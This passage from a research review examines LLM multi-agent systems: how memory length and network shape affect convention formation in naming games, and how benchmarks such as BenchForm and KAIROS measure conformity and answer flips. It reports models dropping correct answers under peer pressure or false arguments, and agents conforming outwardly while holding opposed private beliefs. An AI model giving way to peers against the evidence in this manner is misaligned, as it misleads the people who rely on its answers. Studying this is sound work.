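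Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about such games during training. When they described the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that these answers assumed a single partner. If agents always repeated their first successful letter, different pairs would stay on different letters, so this rule alone cannot produce consensus in a group. The models may still have learned a looser version of the rule from their training data, which weakens the claim that their conventions arise spontaneously. This objection matters less for the effect of memory, because an experimenter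 can compare two memory lengths wherever the agents' habits come from.

### Sixteen agents with windows of two, five and ten

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) varied the memory window and the network together. Sixteen agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model at the time, chose among ten letters. Each agent interacted only with its three neighbours. Its prompt listed its last two, five or ten interactions without identifying the neighbours, and it replied with a letter and no reasoning. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model showed no clear preference among the letters.

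The eight networks come from a 2012 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts. In the four decentralised networks, short paths connect the agents, and an agent's neighbours are seldom neighbours of each other. The other four have tight clusters with longer paths between them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these networks centralised, but "clustered" is a clearer name because they have no lead agent and every agent has the same number of neighbours. Each run lasted 1,600 rounds, or about 200 interactions per agent. There were 18 runs for each combination of network and window, or 432 in total.

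In this study, a group can settle without reaching consensus, for example by splitting into three camps and staying that way. A group has settled once the number of letters in use stays close to its final level. The settling time is the round after which this number never again exceeds its average over the last 50 rounds by more than half a letter.

| Network | Memory window | Matching pairs in the last 50 rounds (%) | Settling time (rounds) | Settling time if the limit is one letter |
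|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6 | 419 | 303 |
| Decentralised | 5 | 91.5 | 482 | 210 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2 | 615 | 322 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2 | 926 | 424 |
| Clustered | 5 | 90.6 | 284 | 93 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1 | 190 | 70 |

With a memory window of ten instead of two, decentralised networks took 615 rounds to settle, up from 419, while clustered networks took 190, down from 926. But the clustered networks settled with different clusters using different letters, so the group as a whole did not agree on one convention.

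Groups with a longer memory window agreed less in both clustered and decentralised networks, ending with more letters in use and fewer matching pairs. More letters remained in clustered networks than in decentralised ones at every window length. Only decentralised groups with a window of two came close to complete agreement.

The speed-up in clustered networks is also better established than the slowdown in decentralised ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert recalculated the settling times with limits from a quarter of a letter to two letters, and report that the pattern holds up to 1.5. It does for clustered networks, but in decentralised networks with a limit of one letter, groups with a window of five settle fastest, and the settling times for windows of two and ten differ by only 19 rounds.

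A group can have many matching pairs and still be far from consensus. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each form 24 linked pairs. If the network divides into two camps joined by two links, and each camp uses a different letter, 22 of the 24 pairs match. A benchmark that recorded only how often pairs match would score this group at 92%, though the group may never agree on a letter.

In all eight networks, agents had fewer matches if they lay on more of the shortest paths between others, as agents linking separate camps do, and this effect was larger with memory windows of five and ten than with two. Agents whose neighbours also knew each other did better, and a longer memory increased their advantage. This fits Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's explanation that a long memory fills up with the same letter inside a cluster but with conflicting letters on a bridge between clusters. A window of two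 is too short to hold one interaction with each of the three neighbours, which may be why clustered groups with short memories took so long to settle.

### How one forgotten move can change a choice

A simple rule called fictitious play describes most of the agents' choices. The agent assumes that its next partner will choose each letter as often as partners did in its memory, and picks the letter with the highest expected payoff. If b is the share of remembered interactions in which the partner chose a letter, that letter is worth

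U = 100 × b − 50 × (1 − b)

Suppose an agent with a window of five remembers that its partners chose M, M, Q, M and Q, from oldest to newest. M appears three times, so it is worth 100 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.4 = 40 points. Q is worth 100 × 0.4 − 50 × 0.6 = 10. The agent chooses M, but its partner chooses Q. The new entry pushes out the oldest M and leaves M, Q, M, Q and Q. Now Q is worth 40 and M is worth 10, so the agent switches to Q.

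An agent with a window of ten might remember the same five moves and, before them, five more choices of M, for a total of eight Ms and two Qs. Its partners would have to choose Q four times in a row before Q took the lead. The longer memory keeps a stray move from changing the agent's choice, but it also keeps the agent choosing a letter that its neighbours have abandoned.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared fictitious play with reinforcement learning, which in their version values each letter by the average payoff the agent has received from choosing it. If the agent had chosen Q in all five rounds above, its average payoff from Q would be 10 points, and M, which it had never tried, would count as zero. Reinforcement learning would then predict that the agent stays with Q, while fictitious play would predict a switch to M. At all three window lengths, fictitious play gave a higher probability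 than reinforcement learning to the letters the agents actually chose.

The fit is good partly because the prompt told agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed next, which is close to a description of fictitious play. Other models follow the instruction in much the same way. Given 240 of the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't rerun the games with these models, so small differences in individual choices could still add up to a different outcome for the group.

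### Replacing the model with a table

Sixteen agents make a small group, but calling a model for every move of 10,000 agents would be very expensive. To avoid most of these calls, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, give the model every memory an agent could have and store the probability of each word in a table. A simulated agent then looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with those probabilities.

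With two words, an interaction has four possible records, because each of the two agents can choose either word. A memory with a window of five holds between zero and five interactions, so the number of possible memories is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = (4⁶ − 1) / 3 = 1,365

The table reproduces the model's behaviour well. In a check with Microsoft's Phi-4 and a window of three, the table's probabilities differed significantly from those of direct calls for 4 of 64 full memories, about as many as expected by chance. Simulated groups also ended on each word about as often as groups of real LLM agents. But the table grows quickly. A window of ten would need about 1.4 million entries, and ten letters with a window of five would need about 10 billion. This helps explain why the large simulations use two words and never vary the memory length.

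Flint and colleagues built tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and tested 11 word pairs, such as "her" and "his", from a benchmark of social stereotypes. In a small group, early luck could lead the agents to settle on either word, but above a certain size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

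Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one a single agent preferred. Llama agents on their own leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". QwQ and Phi-4 groups converged on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", although the four models' first choices were nearly identical. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed these outcomes.

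For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the random simulation with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The negative term counts agents leaving state k, and the sum counts those entering it from every possible meeting. If every memory contains only the same word and the model always repeats it, the group stays in consensus. The equation shows whether the group would return to consensus after a small disturbance. For Llama with "less" and "more", it would not return to consensus on either word, and large groups never agreed.

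These results limit what consensus in the naming game can show about social norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that rewarding agents for matching is already known to produce conventions. If repeated runs in large groups also end with the same word, the choice of word isn't arbitrary.

### Fixed neighbours can help or hinder

Flint and colleagues let every agent meet every other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the same tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, again with a window of five. With three of the four models, groups reached consensus more slowly when agents had fewer neighbours. Llama didn't follow this pattern consistently. In the most extreme case, QwQ groups choosing between "she" and "he" took 12.2 times as long when each agent had four neighbours as when everyone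 could meet.

Having the same few neighbours throughout can also make consensus possible. Large Llama groups never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues kept the number of neighbours the same but reshuffled the links before every interaction, the groups again failed to agree, so the effect depends on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. In most other cases, reshuffling sped up consensus, probably because it broke up local agreements that conflicted with the rest of the group.

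The network that determines which agents can meet can also change which word wins. In groups of 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, and "he" won every run when agents could meet only their four neighbours.

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many agents must always use the rival word to overturn an existing consensus. On the network where the number of neighbours varied most between agents, the median was 3% of the group if these agents had the most neighbours, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest.

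These results neither confirm nor refute the reversal that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found. The memory window was always five, and the networks resemble only the decentralised half of the 16-agent study, because large random networks with few links per agent have hardly any clusters.

Memory can also grow or shrink as a result of the game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which each agent keeps a list of words instead of past moves. One agent proposes a word and the other answers yes or no. After a yes, both keep only that word. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it isn't there already. Groups of 150 agents running on Phi-3 14B at a low temperature, which makes the model's output less random, collected more than 30 words each and failed to agree within 175,000 steps.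 At a high temperature, the lists stayed short and the groups agreed. Temperature had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B and almost none on Mistral 7B.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of Phi-3's failure. The question was "Do we add w to the list?", where w stood for the proposed word. "No" is a sensible answer if the word is already on the list, but the software counted it as a missed agreement.

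### When the agents' interests conflict

In the naming game, both players want the same thing. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in games where each player can gain at the other's expense, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but two players who cooperate each earn more than two who defect. Seven open models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B, played four such games for up to 500 rounds with memory windows of 0 to 80 rounds.

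Some memory helped agents cooperate, because without it they couldn't respond to what their partners had done. But longer memory windows reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 47% of its prisoner's dilemma moves with no memory, 99% with a window of one round and 21% with a window of 80 rounds.

To separate the effect of the memory's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds in one game but replaced 78 of the remembered rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the prompt alone had not caused the collapse. A long record is harmful in these games when it includes old defections, much as a long memory in the naming game retains old letters.

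Written reasoning often made the problem worse. With a window of 80, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in one game when it gave only its move, but cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. This was the game where reasoning affected the model most. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents gave only a letter, so their results may not hold for agents that reason before they act.

### More agents or better memory

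On real tasks, a longer record might help a team learn from earlier work. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared this benefit with the benefit of adding agents. Their system, LLMA-Mem, keeps records of past tasks, turns repeated successes into reusable procedures, and tracks what each agent is good at. They tested it on long sequences of tasks from MultiAgentBench and averaged the task and coordination scores.

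Agents with LLMA-Mem scored higher overall than agents without memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type, by 0.3 to 5.9 points out of 100. The exception was Qwen3-Next-80B on research, where the score fell by 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues also report that LLMA-Mem used up to 171.7% fewer tokens than other memory systems, which cannot be literally true because a reduction cannot exceed 100%.

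For team size, they used 16 research tasks and gave every team LLMA-Mem:

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller teams can outperform larger ones when memory helps them reuse experience. The experiment doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare team sizes without LLMA-Mem. Seven agents beat one with every model, and most wins by smaller teams were by about a point on 16 tasks. The stronger argument for small teams is that they use fewer tokens. Seven Claude agents used 6.4 times as many tokens per task as one and scored 4.4 points higher.

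The overall score is also a poor measure of learning. It averages the scores up to each task and then averages those averages, so early tasks are counted more often than later ones. With 16 tasks, the first has 54 times the weight of the last, so a team that started badly and learned a great deal could score lower than one that started well and learned nothing.

Wu and colleagues compared private, shared and mixed memories in only one setting, coding tasks with Qwen3-32B, and sharing didn't help. Agents with private memories scored 49.4, those with a shared memory 48.6, and those with a mixture 46.9. The researchers suggest that a debugging agent, for example, gets little use from a planning agent's experience.

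### From matching letters to working systems

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert advise developers to choose memory length and network structure together, and to use short memories and decentralised networks for groups that need a common standard. Their results support this for 16 agents choosing letters, but three features of the game make it hard to extend the advice to working systems.

Any letter is as good as any other, so a group cannot agree on a wrong answer. Some real decisions are like this, such as which date format a team of coding agents should use, but a developer can settle that by putting the format in every agent's prompt. In the contract review, however, only one reading of Schedule 2 is correct. Forgetting old messages quickly might help the agents agree, but it might also make them lose the clause they need.

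The agents were also told that matching earns points, so agreeing was a way of following instructions. Their agreement is not evidence that they would conform when matching earns nothing.

Ten past moves take up a few hundred tokens at most, a tiny part of a modern context window. Going from two moves to ten changes how much evidence the agent weighs, but it doesn't test what happens when the window fills up with documents and messages. A real history would usually also include names and reasons. If the agents on the bridges had known which neighbour they were about to meet, they could have used M with one and Q with another, and the penalty for their position might have shrunk or disappeared, even with a long memory.

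## When an agent changes its answer: correction, conformity or chance

In the contract review, Agent B withdrew its correct reading of Schedule 2, which brought the group closer to agreement but made the report worse. To tell such a change from a useful correction, researchers need to know what the agents disagreed about and what each would have answered alone.

### Answers, reasons and values

Two agents disagree in their answers if they give incompatible replies to the same question. They disagree in their reasons if they base their replies on different evidence or reasoning steps, and in their values if they rank the possible outcomes differently.

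Agents that agree on one of these may still disagree on another. Two agents may both conclude that the supply contract binds the company for two years, one because clause 27 gives the schedule priority and the other because it overlooked the termination clause, clause 9. A vote counts them as agreeing, but the second agent may change its answer as soon as someone quotes clause 9. Agents can also read every clause the same way and still disagree about whether to sign, because one gives more weight to a secure supply and the other to the freedom to leave.

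An agent's messages to the group may also differ from the view its prompt assigns to it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the prompts gave 80% of the agents in each group a private belief against a policy and the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". With GPT-4o-mini, conformity rates were between 55 and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. The apparent support for the policy hid a large opposition, but the prompt had more or less asked the agents to conform.

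### Splits, similarity and flips

The simplest measure of disagreement is the answer split, such as three agents for one option and two for another. It suits multiple-choice questions but does not capture the agents' reasons.

For free text, researchers often measure similarity of meaning. Software turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

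similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, applied this measure to 362 debates on topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Both debaters ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. One played an "evidence-driven analyst" and the other a "values-focused ethicist", and nobody told them to agree. Their final positions had an average similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza interprets this as a natural tendency towards consensus.

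Similar wording is weak evidence of agreement. "The company may leave on 30 days' notice" and "The company may not leave on 30 days' notice" share almost every word, and software that measures text similarity often rates such pairs as similar. Two debaters will also share a vocabulary after several rounds on one topic, whichever sides they take. To interpret the similarity score of 0.880, we would need to know the typical score for two texts that clearly take opposite sides of the same question.

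Reza reports that the arguments became more alike after the opening round, but the same trend would appear if the agents narrowed the debate to its main point and neither conceded. The four additional rounds raised similarity by only 0.012, about a seventh of the standard deviation between debates. Contentious topics reportedly made no difference, but the test compared only how widely the scores varied, not how high they were. The measure does respond to the set-up. When two gpt-oss-20B agents were told to be contrarian, their scores were scattered under a neutral moderator and higher under one that tried to build consensus.

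A flip is a change in one agent's answer from one round to the next. If the question has a known answer, researchers can sort flips by direction: wrong to right, right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. The direction doesn't reveal the cause, and there are at least four candidates:

- **Random variation.** A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeating the identical call shows how often.
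- **Reconsideration.** An agent may change its answer merely because someone asks it to answer again. The reflection control, which gives it the extra turn without any messages, shows how often this happens.
- **Conformity.** An agent may adopt an answer because others hold it. A run that shows the other agents' answers but not their reasoning reveals this, since there are no arguments to respond to.
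- **Correction by a good argument.** If full messages change more answers than bare answers do, the reasoning may be responsible. A further run with unsound arguments of the same length shows whether the quality of the reasoning matters.

These comparisons estimate how common each cause is over many questions. They rarely settle why an agent changed one particular answer.

In a hypothetical example, two agents, one in Group A and one in Group B, each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Each agent then answers the questions twice more from the same starting point, once after reading its group's messages and once in the reflection control.

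| | Group A, messages | Group A, control | Group B, messages | Group B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 18 | 22 | 6 | 4 |
| Right to wrong | 6 | 4 | 18 | 24 |
| Wrong to wrong | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All flips | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Right at the end | 72 | 78 | 48 | 40 |

There are 30 flips in every column. Judging by the runs with messages alone, discussion helped in Group A, where the score rose from 60 to 72, and did harm in Group B, where it fell to 48. The controls reverse both conclusions. The agent in Group A would have reached 78 by itself, so the messages cost it six right answers, while the agent in Group B would have dropped to 40, so the messages saved eight. (A real study would need more questions or repeated runs, since gaps of this size could be chance.)

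### BenchForm and the unanimous group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group had unanimously given a wrong answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted the idea for language models. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. Six scripted agents answer before the model does, and there are five protocols:

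- In Raw, the model answers alone.
- In Correct Guidance, the six agents give the right answer.
- In Wrong Guidance, they give the same wrong answer.
- In Trust, they are right for five rounds and then wrong on the question that counts.
- In Doubt, they are wrong for five rounds and then right.

For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right in Raw but wrong with the group present. The table shows this rate as a percentage for the largest model in each series.

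| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

The highest average, in the Doubt column, measures departures from the group rather than conformity, because the group's final answer there is correct and a model that gets the question wrong has moved away from it. The model may have learned to distrust the six agents, or five rounds of wrong answers in the prompt may have confused it. Only the Wrong Guidance and Trust columns show models going along with a mistaken majority.

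Following a majority can also correct errors, which BenchForm measures under Correct Guidance. Qwen2 7B switched to the right answer on 98.7% of the questions it had missed alone, but it also gave up 95.3% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance. It seems to have followed the group whether or not the group was right. Llama 3.1 70B seldom followed the group (12.0% and 9.2%, respectively), so it kept most of its right answers but missed most of the available corrections.

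BenchForm has no reflection control. Its Raw condition is a separate run with a much shorter prompt, so a changed answer may come from the group, the longer prompt or random variation. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is a necessary but not a sufficient test for conformity. Asking the models to explain their answers didn't settle the cause. In a sample of cases counted as conformity, Llama 3 70B's explanations cited the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in 7 of 260.

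Asking models to double-check their answers also had mixed effects. Under Trust, it cut Llama 3 70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

### KAIROS and the effect of past agreement

BenchForm's groups are normally unanimous. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a benchmark that uses mixed groups and tailors them to the model being tested. The model first answers 3,000 questions alone. For each question, the software then generates a fictional record of earlier quiz rounds and a set of fictional peers who answer the current question.

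In the invented record, the peers agreed with the model in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the rounds. The 2025 paper calls this percentage their trust level. The conference version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), calls it rapport, a more accurate term because peers build it by agreeing with the model even when the model is wrong.

In the current round, each peer behaves in one of three ways. A supporting peer repeats the model's own answer. A "hard" opponent gives the most plausible wrong alternative. An "easy" opponent gives the least plausible wrong option if the model was right, and the correct answer if the model was wrong.

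Song and colleagues measure resistance (R), the share of right answers the model keeps, and utility (U), the share of wrong answers it corrects. If the model starts with a share c of right answers, its accuracy after seeing the peers is

c × R + (1 − c) × U

A model that starts at 60% and gives up 30% of its right answers must correct 45% of its wrong ones to break even.

Rapport with its peers had a large effect on Qwen2.5 14B. With no past agreement, the model kept 73.6% of its right answers against the least plausible wrong option and 67.5% against the most plausible. When the peers had always agreed with it before, it kept 51.2% and 54.0%, so an implausible wrong answer was about as effective as a plausible one at changing its mind. When the model was wrong and peers offered the right answer, full rapport had a smaller effect, raising the correction rate from 67.1% to 72.5%.

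Song and colleagues conclude that models usually lose more right answers than they gain. The mix of peers makes this likely, because the software chooses the three behaviours with equal probability. A peer is therefore right only about a third of the time, whether or not the model's first answer was right. The balance could differ among more reliable peers. The five models in the 2025 tests were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and in the 2026 version Song and colleagues report that larger models resist social influence better.

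### How many flips would have happened anyway

BenchForm and KAIROS both compare a model's answers among peers with its answers alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a reflection control, in which the model answers a second time without seeing any messages. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, all five answered again, giving 5,200 cases. Each copy did this in three separate runs. It saw no messages in one, the other agents' answers in another, and their answers with full reasoning in the last.

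The agent changed its answer without receiving any messages in 37.0% of cases. In 29.3% of the 3,277 cases where it didn't, it adopted another agent's answer after seeing answers without the reasoning, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent changed its answer only when it could also read the reasoning.

| When the agent changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Total |
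|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 452 | 727 | 744 | 1,923 |
| After seeing only answers | 295 | 349 | 316 | 960 |
| Only after seeing reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 | 487 |

Without the control, the study would have counted 2,436 flips in the run with bare answers. In more than half of these, the agent also changed its answer when it saw nothing, and only 960 flips meet the stricter definition.

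Even the 29.3% is probably partly due to chance. When Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in a harder science test three times, pairs of answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. An agent that kept its answer in one reflection run might have changed it in another, and when the group is already split on a question, a random change can easily match a peer's answer. The wording of the control also matters. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

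A flip that follows an argument isn't necessarily a correction. Slightly more of the 487 flips that required reasoning went from right to wrong than the reverse, even though these look like the best candidates for correction by argument. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give way, and had a single peer give a wrong answer in each. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it was given alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that didn't address the question, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but false argument. Generic text lowered adoption by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the false argument led to the highest adoption in all three models tested. The longer messages may have been more persuasive partly because of their length.

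Reading other agents' full reasoning improved individual answers but not the group's decisions. On the disputed questions, agents were right 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% after reading full reasoning. A majority vote over all 4,900 questions scored 77.35% in both cases, because reading the reasoning changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. Sharing full reasoning also used 57% more tokens.

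Models differ widely in how often they change their answers. In the reflection control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see other agents' answers, so the group made its agents more stable. A benchmark that attributed every change to social influence would have wrongly concluded that the group made them less stable.

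### When following the majority makes sense

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent, working independently, is right 70% of the time. An agent chooses A and then learns that three others chose B. The odds in favour of B are

(0.7 / 0.3)³ × (0.3 / 0.7) = (0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 5.4

or a probability of about 84%. The agent should switch, even if none of the others gives a reason. But if two of the three simply copied the other one, they add no evidence. One independent judgment then stands against another, and B has a probability of 50%. The agent would see the same three messages in both cases. Copies of one model that tend to make the same mistakes fall somewhere in between.

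Adopting an unexplained answer can therefore be a reasonable use of evidence, and BenchForm gives a model no way to detect that the six agents' answers are scripted. If models used the group as evidence, they would defer more on questions they find hard. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports this pattern within each of twelve models, on average. The six that solved at least 70% of the tasks alone conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for Asch's human subjects, although the tasks were different. The study found no statistically significant link between ability and conformity across the twelve models.

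How much an agent gains by deferring to its peers depends on how many of them are right. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which GPT-4o was wrong and had stuck to its answer in the reflection control, and showed it four invented peer answers. Its final answer was right in 5.6% of cases when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the ordinary debates, 49% of such agents had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority.

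Discouraging all conformity is a poor remedy because it suppresses helpful changes along with harmful ones. Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to change their answers that they should judge independently. Both kinds of change became rarer, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction did help when the researchers gave it to agents that were already right, but they needed the answer key to identify those agents, and a working system doesn't have one.

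### A majority with nothing behind it

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents no evidence to weigh. Each agent in a group held one of two meaningless options, labelled with letters. The software picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others and their current choices, and asked which option it would support. There was no right answer, no reward for matching and no instruction to agree. The study's ten models date from 2023 and 2024, although it appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026).

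If m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the other, the probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2, and an agent joins the larger side with a probability of 60% if β is 1 and 82% if β is 3.75, the value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour. Each agent that joins makes the majority larger for the next one.

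A group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if β is greater than about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With most models, β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though they ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined.

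The agents had no memory and couldn't see their own current choice, so they had no earlier judgment to abandon. Only the number of supporters distinguished the options in the prompt. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models' preference for "yes" was strong enough to break the pattern. The experiment shows that models tend to copy a majority when they have no other basis for choosing. De Marzo told Öz that it shows "a basic ingredient" of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

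Majority-following can also override a model's own preference. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), evenly divided groups moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but groups that started with a large enough majority for "biological sex classification" stayed with it. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B didn't show this effect, and results differed for other pairs of opinions.

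### The same committee on another day

Random variation affects whole groups as well as single answers. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five agents discussed 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. In every round, the agents stated how strongly they favoured each of a question's three options. The researchers ran the same committee about 20 times and tracked how far apart the runs' preferences were on average.

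Runs with GPT-4.1-mini diverged even at temperature 0, where many users expect nearly identical outputs. On one health question, the fitted trend implies that the distance between runs grew by a factor of about 1.5 between rounds 3 and 20 for five identical agents without roles. The factor was 2.5 when the agents had roles such as chair, 5 when they ran on different models, and 2.4 when they had both roles and different models.

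To test whether randomness in the commercial service was the only cause, Shimao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B on their own hardware with all randomness removed. Exact repeats produced identical transcripts. But when the researchers reworded or reformatted the question without changing its meaning, the discussions diverged and often ended in a different recommendation. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that exact replay shows only that one starting point leads to one transcript, and doesn't show what happens after a small change.

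The decisions were often more stable when the agents judged once, without discussion, so discussion seems to magnify differences that the wording introduced. The policy questions have no correct answers, so a committee that changes its recommendation isn't necessarily wrong. But a researcher who runs a committee once with a persuasive message and once without can't attribute a changed decision to the message, because a harmless rewording might have changed it too.

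Memory affects this instability, as it affected agreement in the naming game. When Shimao and colleagues reduced the number of past arguments each agent could see from 15 to 3, the runs diverged more slowly on all four questions they tested.

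## Whether agreement after a debate counts as evidence

Suppose three agents discuss the supply contract and all conclude that it binds the company for two years. Most people would trust this answer more than the word of one agent. Their trust rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The agents give the same answer.
2. Each agent judged the question for itself.
3. Each agent is right more often than a guess would be.

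Agreement among agents makes an answer more likely to be right if each agent is often right and judges separately. A transcript shows whether the agents agree, and a test with known answers shows how often each one is right. But agents that have read one another's messages no longer judge separately. In a debate among three agents, two may hold their answer only because the third wrote it first.

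The loss can be large. Take a question with two possible answers and three agents that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

or 78.4%. This is a small case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, by which the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more such voters join. If the three agents always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the extra agents add nothing.

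Shared errors reduce the value of unanimity even more. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time are all right with probability 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.027, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If the agents always err together, they always agree, and their answer is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent's.

### How many independent voters a group is worth

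Most groups fall between these extremes. To place them, score an agent 1 on each question it gets right and 0 on each it gets wrong. The correlation between two agents' scores, ρ (rho), is 0 if one agent's errors don't help to predict the other's and 1 if both miss exactly the same questions. For two agents that are each right with probability p,

ρ = (P(both right) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

If two agents are each right with probability p = 0.7 and their answers are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions. If both are right on 59.5%, the correlation ρ between their correctness is (0.595 − 0.49) / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

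Correlation makes the share of right votes in a group swing more widely from one question to the next. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the variance of this share for n agents as

p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and asks how many independent agents would have the same variance. The answer is the effective number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

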